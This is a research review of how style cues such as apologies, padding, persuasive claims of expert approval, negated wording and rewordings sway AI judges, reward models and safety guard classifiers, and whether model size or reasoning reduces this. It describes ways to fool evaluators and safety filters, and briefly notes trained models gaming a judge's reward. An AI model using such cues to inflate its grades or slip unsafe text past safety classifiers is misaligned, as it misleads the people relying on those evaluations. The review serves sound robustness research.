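# Whether Larger Models and Explicit Reasoning Make AI Judges Less Easily Swayed by Style

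## What does it mean for an AI judge to be swayed by style, and how is it measured?

An AI judge is a language model that grades text, usually text written by another language model. Developers use AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a travel blog post or advice has no answer key that a simple program could check. The practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge", spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

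A verdict can also depend on features unrelated to how good or safe the text is. An opening apology, some padding, or a line claiming that most people prefer answer B can reverse it. Such features are style cues, and a judge's susceptibility is how much its verdicts change when only a style cue changes. Many research teams try to reduce susceptibility by using the largest and most capable model they can get. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) criticised this choice as unexamined. Another common hope is that a judge will ignore the cue if it reasons before it answers. Testing either idea requires a careful definition of being swayed.

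### What judges do and where their verdicts go

In pairwise choice, an AI judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, or declares a tie. In scoring, it reads one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. In labelling, which is common in safety work, it marks a text as safe or unsafe. Experiments on style mostly use pairwise choice, because a reversed choice is easy to count.

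Public benchmarks are the most visible use of AI judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) studied three of them. In MT-Bench, a judge scores answers to 80 two-part questions. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model.

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models. A developer can write a rubric, have a judge assess each criterion and combine the results into a single reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. The model then tends to learn to produce whatever the judge rewards. In experiments from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against an ordinary judge earned rising rewards from it while their scores from a more trusted judge began to fall.

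According to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), large-scale safety evaluation depends almost entirely on AI judges because there is often no single correct answer about whether a reply is safe.

### Four groups of cues

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve biases in AI judges, and *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve that partly overlap with them. The style cues on these lists, together with the wording of the question, fall into four groups.

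Length and format are two style cues that can sway a judge. To test the effect of length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the new list before the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list that made each point twice. Adding bold headings likewise changes an answer's format without changing its content.

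Tone covers apology, confidence and warmth. Zhou and colleagues illustrate confidence with the false statement "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9", set against a plainly worded true one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant put an apology and a refusal before a text that complied with the request anyway (ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real). For warmth, they added a closing offer of further help.

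Tests of framing change the question while keeping the judged text the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked judges whether a response was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. A judge that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tried smaller wording changes, such as using "factually correct" in one version and "accurate" in the other. The negated question is a harder test because a weak model may misread the negation.

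The last group consists of labels about source or popularity: a model's name, an invented citation, or a sentence saying that 90% of people prefer Assistant B. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) had four models rate 4,800 statements and varied only the stated author, who was either another language model or a person of a given nationality. The models agreed closely when they saw no author, but much less when they saw one. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that labels such as "expert" also shift verdicts, though the judges hardly ever mention these labels in their written explanations.

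Position bias is the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). It is not a style cue, because the test sets the order of the answers, but researchers often measure it alongside style cues, and it can distort their results. The test set of Ye and colleagues always showed the better answer first, so a judge that favoured first answers looked accurate. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, noticed this and shuffled the order. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their own benchmark partly because a judge that always answered "A" got a perfect result.

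A judge that favors one position can appear to favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the longer answer was in slot A in 34 of 50 pairs. The researchers counted verdicts by answer length rather than by slot, but a judge that always picked slot A would still have chosen the longer answer 34 times. Running every pair in both orders is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant average the two results, while Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same answer wins both times.

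### The basic experiment

A researcher asks the judge to compare pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair is known to be better, and records its verdicts. The researcher then changes only one cue, asks again, and counts how many verdicts changed.

Under Zhou and colleagues' formal definition, a verdict should depend only on the answers' quality, Q. A judge is biased if changing an irrelevant feature Z, or the surrounding context C, systematically changes the verdict while Q stays fixed. This definition excludes mistakes that no irrelevant cue caused, such as simply accepting 7 as the square root of 36.

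Keeping Q fixed is the hard part. A sentence about the 90% can come from a template, but adding padding or an emotional tone requires a language model to rewrite each answer, and the rewrite may change more than the style. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the rewritten pairs to a second strong model and dropped those where it no longer preferred the better answer. They drew 500 pairs for each cue and kept 291 for length and 397 for emotional tone. The second model is itself an AI judge, so the filter may have removed some of the pairs on which the cue works best.

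Most of the results rest on a few measures:

- Accuracy before and after is the share of verdicts that pick the better answer, first without the cue and then with it.
- The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same once the cue is there, whether they were right or wrong.
- The consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the researcher sends the identical prompt a second time.
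- The net win rate comes from a different set-up, in which the judge compares a text with an altered copy of itself. It is the share of comparisons that the copy wins minus the share that the original wins.

In that last set-up, the correct verdict is always a tie. If the copy wins 60 comparisons out of 100, the original wins 10 and the rest are ties, the net win rate is +50%. The scale runs from −100% to +100%, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured a net win rate of +97% for one judge when an apology was added. A score of zero can mean that the judge correctly called every comparison a tie, or that its errors cancelled out.

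When a judge compares two nearly identical texts, it has little basis for choosing between them except the cue. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore ran a second, more realistic test on answers from two different models. They added the cue to all of one model's answers and measured how much that model's win rate changed.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and picks the better answer in 80. A researcher then adds a cue, such as a confident tone, to the wrong answer in every pair. Ten correct verdicts become wrong, and two wrong ones become correct.

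| | Right with the cue | Wrong with the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the cue | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong without the cue | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. Twelve of the 100 verdicts changed, so the robustness rate, the share that stayed the same, is 88%. If six verdicts had changed in each direction, the robustness rate would still be 88%, but accuracy would have stayed at 80%, so accuracy alone can fail to show that the cue changes a judge's verdicts. Zhou and colleagues also measure the share of originally right verdicts that turn wrong, which here is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

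Some of those changes may be chance. Suppose 4 verdicts also change when the researcher reruns the original prompts without any cue. The consistency rate is then 96%, and Lukassen and colleagues would subtract the robustness rate from it: 96 − 88 = 8. Only about 8 of the 12 changes can be put down to the cue. (That accuracy also fell by 8 points is a coincidence.)

Ignoring rerun noise can reverse a comparison between judges. Ayyagari set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero and still found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed on identical reruns, depending on the judge. Lukassen and colleagues compared ordinary AI judges of 2026 with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. By the robustness rate, the median typed model looked steadier in eight of eleven tests. After subtracting rerun noise,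 it looked steadier in only three, because the typed models hardly ever changed a verdict by chance. Even with this correction, a very noisy judge can look immune to a cue because its verdicts already change so often without one. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret results from any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

Measured accuracy also depends on which answer contains the cue. A judge that marks down answers for having citations will look very accurate if the citations are always in the worse answer. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the median typed model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer cut it to 41%.

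A robustness rate measured on one set of pairs does not necessarily apply to another, because judges reverse close verdicts more easily. For most cues, the typed models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those they had given with a probability above 0.9.

### When a changed verdict is not a mistake

A judge that often picks the longer answer may be right, because longer answers can be better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) points out that informative answers tend to be long, and in the human votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, annotators chose the longer response about 70% of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that earlier length tests were flawed because the extra words could change the quality of the answer, so they rephrased texts at greater length with the same meaning instead.

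Other cues have the same problem. An emotional rewrite can make an explanation less clear, and an invented citation may deserve distrust. One check is whether the same change in style also affects human judgments. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that when texts were recast as stories, the share of harmful texts that one safety judge missed rose by 24 percentage points, while human judgments stayed virtually the same.

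High agreement with humans, the usual test of a judge, does not show that the judge resists being swayed by style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the hypothetical example of a data set in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. A judge that had only learned to spot apologies would agree with the human labels very often, but would fail when an unsafe reply began with "I'm sorry". Consistent with this concern, the judges in their results that agreed most with people were not reliably the hardest to sway.

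Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models, both built on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Reward models are language models that output a single score instead of text. Both picked the better answer about 83% of the time, but cues changed 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts to wrong ones and 23.3% of the other's.

### What counts as reasoning, and what counts as scale

"Reasoning" can mean several things in this literature. One is prompted chain of thought, in which an ordinary model is told to write out its steps before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, presenting the answers to each in both orders. The judge failed 14 times out of 20 with the default prompt and 6 times when it first had to solve the problem itself. The prompt improved accuracy, but the result does not show whether a confident tone would still have swayed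 the judge.

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, is trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. Researchers can compare one with a non-reasoning model from the same base model or series (a matched pair), but the extra training may have changed other behaviors too. A thinking mode turns long reasoning on or off within one model, which allows a cleaner comparison.

The label "ordinary" can mislead, because judges described that way may still reason before giving a verdict. Hwang and colleagues gave all 14 of their judges chain-of-thought prompts, so even the ordinary ones reasoned in writing. The ordinary judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested wrote a short explanation before each verdict, and hidden reasoning could not be switched off in two of them.

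Scale here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, not how new the model is or how well it scores on benchmarks. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 were much less prone to position bias than judges from 2024, but they could not attribute differences between models to size or training data because companies keep most of that information private. The two reward models with equal accuracy are the same size, so the differences between them come from their training.

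The best available comparison is between large and small models from the same family and release, as Hwang and colleagues did with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Even these models may differ in more than size, since Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suspect that some small models learned from the outputs of larger models in the same family and picked up a preference for apologetic answers that way.

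## Are larger models less swayed when they judge general quality?

Larger models are less swayed by some cues but not others. Within a single model family, larger judges contradict themselves far less when a question is negated, and a claim of expert approval inflates their scores less. They are not consistently better at resisting an ordinary rewording, a reminder of the judge's supposed past verdicts, or a fluent chain of mistaken reasoning. The largest differences in favour of bigger models come from comparing different companies' models, which differ in much more than size.

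### The early case for scale

A repeated-list test that Zheng and colleagues ran in 2023 gave early support to the idea that stronger judges are less easily swayed. A judge failed if it preferred an answer padded by doubling its list to the original answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). The judges did return a tie when the two answers were identical, so they were able to recognise one.

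Twenty-three answers is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Its cause is less clear. GPT-4 was newer than GPT-3.5 and better at most tasks, and OpenAI did not disclose its size. Claude-v1 came from a different company and had its own quirks, including a preference for the name "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, the share of Claude-v1's verdicts that stayed the same after the answers were swapped rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, while GPT-4's share hardly changed.

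In 2024 Ye and colleagues made the first broad check, with 12 biases and six judges. Claude 3.5 was the steadiest overall, but no judge led on every cue. These are the robustness rates for four of the cues, in percent:

| Judge | Longer answer | Emotional tone | Majority claim | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.0 | 80.4 | 68.8 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 65.3 | 63.8 | 84.6 |
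| GPT-4o | 97.7 | 69.9 | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.2 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 86.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.7 | 67.9 | 69.0 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 88.4 | 65.1 | 71.0 | 77.9 |

The stronger judges did much better than ChatGPT on invented citations. GPT-4-Turbo changed only slightly more verdicts than when it saw the same prompt twice, while ChatGPT changed about 24 percentage points more. On majority claims, Claude 3.5 was the weakest of the six judges, even after correcting for rerun noise.

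ChatGPT's lead on emotional tone is also too large to be rerun noise, but it is less clearly a strength because an emotional rewrite can make an answer worse. The judges generally preferred the plain version, and ChatGPT may have been less sensitive to the difference in quality.

No two of these six judges differ only in size. Zhou and colleagues later varied size directly. Among judges that write their verdicts as text, cues turned a smaller share of correct verdicts into wrong ones as the models grew. Among reward models, that share stayed roughly level even though accuracy rose. The team appears to have trained the judges in this comparison against bias, so the trend may not hold for models as their developers released them.

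### Padding in newer judges

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from MiniMax, another Chinese company. They added a fixed, harmless padding string to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

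That result compares one company's smallest model with another company's main products, so the difference may not come from size alone. Within Qwen3, most of the accuracy gain seems to come between 1.7B and 4B. The 1.7B judge picked the better LLMBar answer 46.3% of the time, which is close to chance, while the 4B judge managed 61.7% and the 32B judge 67.8%. Among the steps between adjacent sizes, only the one from 1.7B to 4B remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On PandaLM, a broader set of pairs, the 32B judge did no better than the 1.7B one (76.9% against 77.9%).

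It makes sense that padding would sway the smallest model most, since it could barely tell the answers apart. Across the eight judges, those with higher accuracy on LLMBar changed fewer verdicts when the answers swapped places (a correlation of −0.96). However, the eight models come from only two companies, so they aren't independent cases, and the correlation can't separate the effect of size from the other differences between Qwen3 and MiniMax.

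The direction of length bias also varies by vendor. In *Judging the Judges*, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and a Llama model favoured answers expanded with filler, Claude leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. On ordinary benchmark answers, length bias may already be so small that a larger model could reduce it only slightly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges on MT-Bench, but cautions that other rubrics or tasks might give a different result.

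### Negated and reworded questions

The best evidence that size helps comes from the framing study by Hwang and colleagues. Their 14 judges answered each question in a positive and a negated form, across four tasks:

- whether an answer to a question was truthful (1,000 items)
- whether a response gave usable help towards a prohibited goal, which is known as jailbreak detection (300 items)
- whether a text was toxic (1,000 items)
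- whether a sentence was grammatical (1,000 items)

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both forms. It covers the two families whose model sizes are public.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
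| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.0 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 | 32.7 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 10.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |

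The Llama rows show the effect of size separately from that of a newer release. For this cue, going from 8B to 70B within Llama 3.1 cut the average inconsistency by two thirds. Llama 3.3, a newer release, has almost the same average as Llama 3.1 at 70B.

Qwen 2.5 improves less smoothly with size. The 3B model did worse than the 1.5B one, and the 14B model gave contradictory judgments on 71% of the toxicity items. Without the toxicity task, the 14B average would be 11.6%, between the 7B model's 20.4% and the 32B model's 8.2%. An outlier that large shows that representing each size with one model and one task can be misleading.

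The gains also level off. Qwen 2.5 improved by only about one point between 32B and 72B. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini had nearly the same average (5.8% and 5.7%), but GPT-5 did worse on jailbreak detection (10.7% against 6.7%).

Part of the improvement is probably just that larger models read the questions more accurately. A judge that guessed at random would contradict itself half the time. Llama 3.2 1B did so on 92% of the grammar items, roughly what would happen if it overlooked the negation and answered the same question twice. Something besides size also seems to affect which way the models lean, since every Llama judge from 1B to 70B tended slightly towards yes and every OpenAI judge slightly towards no.

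Bellibatlu and colleagues tested wording without any negation, which removes the problem of misreading negation. They gave 25 judges reworded instructions and corrected the results for variation between reruns. Among the Qwen3 judges, rewording lowered agreement on fact-checking by 6.0 points at 8B, 4.2 at 14B and 4.4 at 32B. On choosing the more relevant passage, the drops were 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points. They concluded that parameter count does not predict stability within a model family.

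When the judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, the 32B judge gave the same rating under both wordings of the prompt 70% of the time, against 56% for the 8B judge. Compared with repeating an identical prompt, rewording it lowered agreement by 27.2 points for the 32B judge and 16.8 for the 8B judge, which would make the larger judge look worse. But the 8B judge agreed with itself on only 73% of identical prompts, too few for Bellibatlu and colleagues to interpret its drop.

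In the same data, the Llama results are more favorable to larger models. The 70B judge lost less agreement than the 8B judge on all four tasks (4.8 points against 11.4 on facts, for example). But the two models differ in release as well as size, because the 70B model is Llama 3.3 and the 8B model is older. Together, the two studies suggest that larger models are much better at understanding a negated question, but perhaps only a little better at ignoring word choice.

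### Persuasive claims in graded work

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the framing study, tested whether persuasion changes judges' scores. Fourteen judges scored wrong solutions to maths problems from six benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o wrote the solutions with deliberate errors, and human reviewers checked that each still had a traceable line of reasoning. The researchers then added one of seven kinds of persuasive remark, such as flattery or a claim of expert approval, and compared the new score with the original.

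They concluded that increasing model size does not substantially reduce the problem. They counted how many of 42 combinations of benchmark and persuasive remark raised a judge's average score. Persuasion succeeded more often with Llama 3.1 70B than with Llama 3.1 8B, and more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini.

This count is limited because it includes any rise, however small, and ignores falls. Llama 3.1 8B often gave lower scores when shown a persuasive remark. A claim of expert approval shifted the 8B judge's scores by 5.2% on average across the benchmarks, mostly downwards, and the 70B judge's by only 1.3%. If we count changes in both directions, the smaller judge was less steady on this cue. Hwang and colleagues would consider some of those falls desirable, since they think an ideal judge might penalise attempts at manipulation.

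Qwen 2.5 has the most model sizes. The next table shows the average change in score across the six benchmarks for two of the remarks. One says that an expert checked the solution. The other, which the researchers call "consistency", says that the judge has rated similar work highly before.

| Qwen 2.5 judge | Expert approval | Past verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | +8.6% | +3.7% |
| 3B | +5.4% | +8.5% |
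| 7B | +3.4% | +7.9% |
| 14B | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| 72B | +0.9% | +4.0% |

The effect of expert approval shrinks with each step up in model size. The appeal to past verdicts has its largest effect in the middle of the range, and it swayed the 72B judge more than the 14B or 1B judge. Hwang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may understand persuasive language better and therefore respond to it more. That could explain the results for past verdicts, but it doesn't fit the shrinking effect of expert approval.

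These effects are small in absolute terms. For the 72B judge, an appeal to past verdicts raised scores by about 0.13 points out of 5. The same judge gave the wrong solutions an average of about 3.4 without any persuasion, which is a much bigger failure. The experiment also compares each altered solution with the original, rather than with a copy containing a neutral remark, so some of the change may come from adding a sentence, whatever it says.

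The effect persisted when the judge chose between two solutions. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, one set of solutions won 36% of comparisons before the researchers added persuasive remarks to it and up to 42% afterwards.

The researchers also tried to protect that 14B judge with two changes to its prompt, using problems from the MATH benchmark. Under the standard prompt, the judge gave only a number. Asking for a chain of thought first tended to make the inflation worse, because the judge often included the persuasive remark in its justification and treated it as a reason for a higher score. A direct instruction to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some remarks, including the appeal to past verdicts, but not others. Because this test covered a single mid-sized model on one benchmark, it shows that reasoning can backfire but not how often.

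*AMEL* (2026) tested the effect of a real conversation history, rather than a claim about past verdicts, by measuring whether earlier positive or negative messages pull the next judgment in the same direction. Ten of its 12 models showed a significant bias. Among Anthropic's models, the effect was slightly smaller in the larger ones: 0.22 standard deviations for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.18 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.17 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed half the effect of the company's Nano model (0.17 against 0.34). Among Google's models, the effect was greater in the larger one (0.27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro against 0.18 for Flash), although the study treats that comparison with caution. These comparisons rank models by product tier, not parameter count.

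### Judges that see the answerer's reasoning

Reasoning models often show their working, which gives a judge more evidence but also more fluent text that could mislead it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this by having judges say whether they were sure an answer was correct, first with the answer alone and then with the answerer's chain of thought included. The judges had to reply without reasoning of their own.

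The answers came from four sets of 500 questions, two on general facts and two on mathematics. The researchers classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong judges, based on their size and how well they answered such questions themselves. They classed the rest, including Llama 3.1 70B, as weak.

The following results are for 500 answers by Qwen3 8B to Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. Each figure is the share of all 500 answers that were wrong but that the judge accepted, so the worst possible score is 76.8%.

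| Judge | Answer alone | With reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 38.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.4 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0 | 5.8 |

Seeing the reasoning made every weak judge accept more wrong answers, while two strong judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude, used it to catch errors they had missed without it. Claude also became stricter, and the share of answers that were right but that it rejected rose from 2.2% to 10.2%.

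Size within a family explains little of this. Qwen3 32B's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by only 4.4 points after it saw reasoning, compared with 27.6 for the 8B model, but it was already accepting most of them beforehand, and all three Qwen3 judges ended at about the same rate. The two Llama judges were swayed by almost the same amount, 11.8 and 12.6 points, although the 70B model made fewer mistakes than the 8B model both before and after.

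The strong judges' advantage also depended on which model had written the reasoning. They could spot a small model's mistakes, but the mistakes of a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, misled strong and weak judges alike. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 53.6% of its answers wrong. When GPT-4o saw only the answers, it accepted wrong ones amounting to 9.2% of all answers. When it also saw the reasoning, that figure rose to 46.8%, or almost nine in ten of the wrong answers. The figure rose from 9.6% to 50.2% when DeepSeek-V3.1 itself was the judge, and from 6.2% to 33.8% for Claude. For Qwen3 8B, a weak judge, it reached 48.6% with the reasoning shown.

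A chain of reasoning can contain real evidence about the answer, so it may not count as a style cue at all. Tu and colleagues therefore ran a second test that isolates fluency. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, about things like the boiling point of water, at the start of the reasoning, which broke its flow but left the answer unchanged. In the new sample, 44.8% of the answers were right. Llama 3.1 8B hardly reacted to the insertions, accepting 92.8% of all answers, down from 97.2%. Within Qwen3, acceptance fell by about 30 points at both 8B and 14B but by only 10 at 32B, so the largest model was the steadiest. The strong judges reacted sharply. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, which means that DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly every correct answer.

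## Are larger models less swayed when they judge safety and harm?

The framing study by Hwang and colleagues found that larger models handle negated questions about toxicity or jailbreaks much better than smaller ones. Size helps safety judges less against other cues. Larger judges agree with human annotators slightly more often, and an apology or odd phrasing tends to sway them somewhat less, but there are clear exceptions. In the one study that allows a direct comparison, training a small safety classifier to ignore wording helped more than switching to a larger one.

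### Apologies in front of unsafe answers

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the broadest comparison of large and small safety judges in March 2025. They tested 11 judges from five families, with at least one larger and one smaller model from each. Trained annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, self-harm and sexually explicit content. Several language models answered the prompts, and the researchers grouped the answers into 2,303 pairs. Half the pairs concern child sexual abuse material, so the results depend heavily on that category.

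The researchers changed these answers in five ways. They added an apology and refusal at the start, cited a fake source, added a friendly offer of more help at the end, reworded the answer to make it longer, or swapped the order of the pair. The judge then picked the safer answer or declared a tie.

Each change went through the two tests described earlier. The first compared an answer with its own altered copy, where the right verdict is a tie, and the second compared one model's altered answers with another model's. The table shows the results for apologies in percentage points, where positive numbers mean the judge favoured the apologetic text. The last column shows how often the judge agreed with the human annotators on unaltered pairs.

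| Judge | Net win rate against an identical text | Shift in win rate between two models | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | 69% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | 66% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | 68% |
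| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | 65% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

The first test shows no trend with model size. The larger model was steadier in the Claude and Command R families and less steady in the Llama and GPT-4 families. The two Mistral models were equally steady.

The second test is closer to how developers use judges, and its results are better for large models. In four of the five families, the larger model shifted less than the smaller one, usually by half or more. Rerun noise doesn't explain these gaps, since repeating a run never moved a judge's win rates by more than 0.6 points. But with only five families, the larger model would shift less in at least four of them nearly one time in five even if size made no difference. Which OpenAI and Anthropic models are larger is also partly a guess, based on price and product tier.

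Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant saw no clear link between size and the effect of a fake source, but their results in the second test tend in the same direction as those for apologies. The fake source lowered a model's score by 8 points with Command R as the judge but only 1 with Command R Plus, and by 5 points with Claude 3 Haiku but not at all with Sonnet. Among the GPT-4 judges, the larger models again showed no advantage. No judge rewarded the fake source by more than a trivial amount. This is odd because real citations are common in safe answers about misinformation.

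Most of the smaller models were less swayed than their larger counterparts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. In the second test, order shifted win rates by 18 points for Llama 3 70B but 4 for the 8B model, by 13 for Command R Plus but none for Command R, and by 12 for Mistral Large but 1 for Mixtral. Claude and GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern. Order effects matter less than these differences imply, because a developer can run every pair in both orders and average the results. Developers have no equally simple way to correct for the effect of apologetic wording.

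### Human agreement and answer length

The judges agreed with the annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. The larger model agreed more often in the Llama, Claude and Mistral families, by three to five percentage points. The two Command R models tied, and GPT-4o mini agreed slightly more often than the larger models in its family.

Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement with humans, so a developer choosing a judge by that measure alone would pick it, even though it strongly favoured apologies when the texts were otherwise identical. The steadiest judge, Command R Plus, had the joint lowest agreement. A judge that called ties too readily would also be steady and agree less with humans, so Command R Plus's steadiness may not come entirely from a better grasp of safety.

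Length made little difference when the meaning stayed the same. In the second test, it changed no judge's win rate by more than 2 points. In the first, however, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral penalized the longer copy, with net win rates of −25% and −22%, whereas the usual worry is that judges favor longer answers.

These results call for caution for two reasons. Command R wrote the longer versions, so the Command R judges may have been reacting to their own family's style. The judges' prompt also included a worked example in which a longer rewording of an answer counted as a tie, so the judges had already seen how to handle added length. The prompt had no such example for apologies.

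All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, and they were prompted to answer without explanation. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggested that a chain of thought might make judges less swayed by these cues, but did not test this.

### Panels of judges

Because Command R was biased against apologies and most of the others were biased towards them, a panel might cancel out some of its members' biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels that decided by majority vote. One contained the larger models from each family and another the smaller ones. The third had only three members (Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), which they picked for their individual results and because Sonnet and Llama leaned towards opposite positions.

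The hand-picked panel was the steadiest, ahead of the panel of larger models, and it agreed with humans almost as often (70% of the time against 71%). Apologies and answer order still swayed its verdicts. Voting can only cancel a bias that the members don't share, and two of these three judges favoured apologies. The researchers also chose the members after seeing how each did on the same data, so the panel might do worse on new answers.

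### Rewording and safety classifiers

Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Many developers use them to filter chatbot conversations and score safety tests. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested two sizes from each of three families: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma.

The researchers gave a small Qwen model prompts from ToxiGen, a data set of toxic and harmless statements, and then had the same model reword its responses. A response counted as flipped if at least one rewording changed the classifier's label. They calculated the share of flipped responses separately for those the classifier had first scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous or clearly safe, and averaged the three shares. They repeated the test with rewordings in four unusual styles, including legalese and pirate talk.

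The table gives these averages as percentages. The last column shows the result on ordinary rewordings after the researchers trained each classifier to give all versions of a response the same score.

| Classifier | Ordinary rewording | Unusual styles | Ordinary rewording, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 | 63.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 | 49.7 | 24.7 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 | 54.9 | 15.2 |
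| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 | 35.9 | 9.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 | 52.3 | 6.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 | 45.5 | 15.7 |

On ordinary rewordings, the larger classifiers did better by only 0.5 to 6.4 points, and not in every group. Granite Guardian 8B flipped on 60% of the responses it had scored as clearly unsafe, compared with 36% for the 2B model. On unusual styles, the larger classifier flipped less often in all nine comparisons, which covered three model families and three groups of responses. This is probably the best evidence that size makes a safety judge harder to sway.

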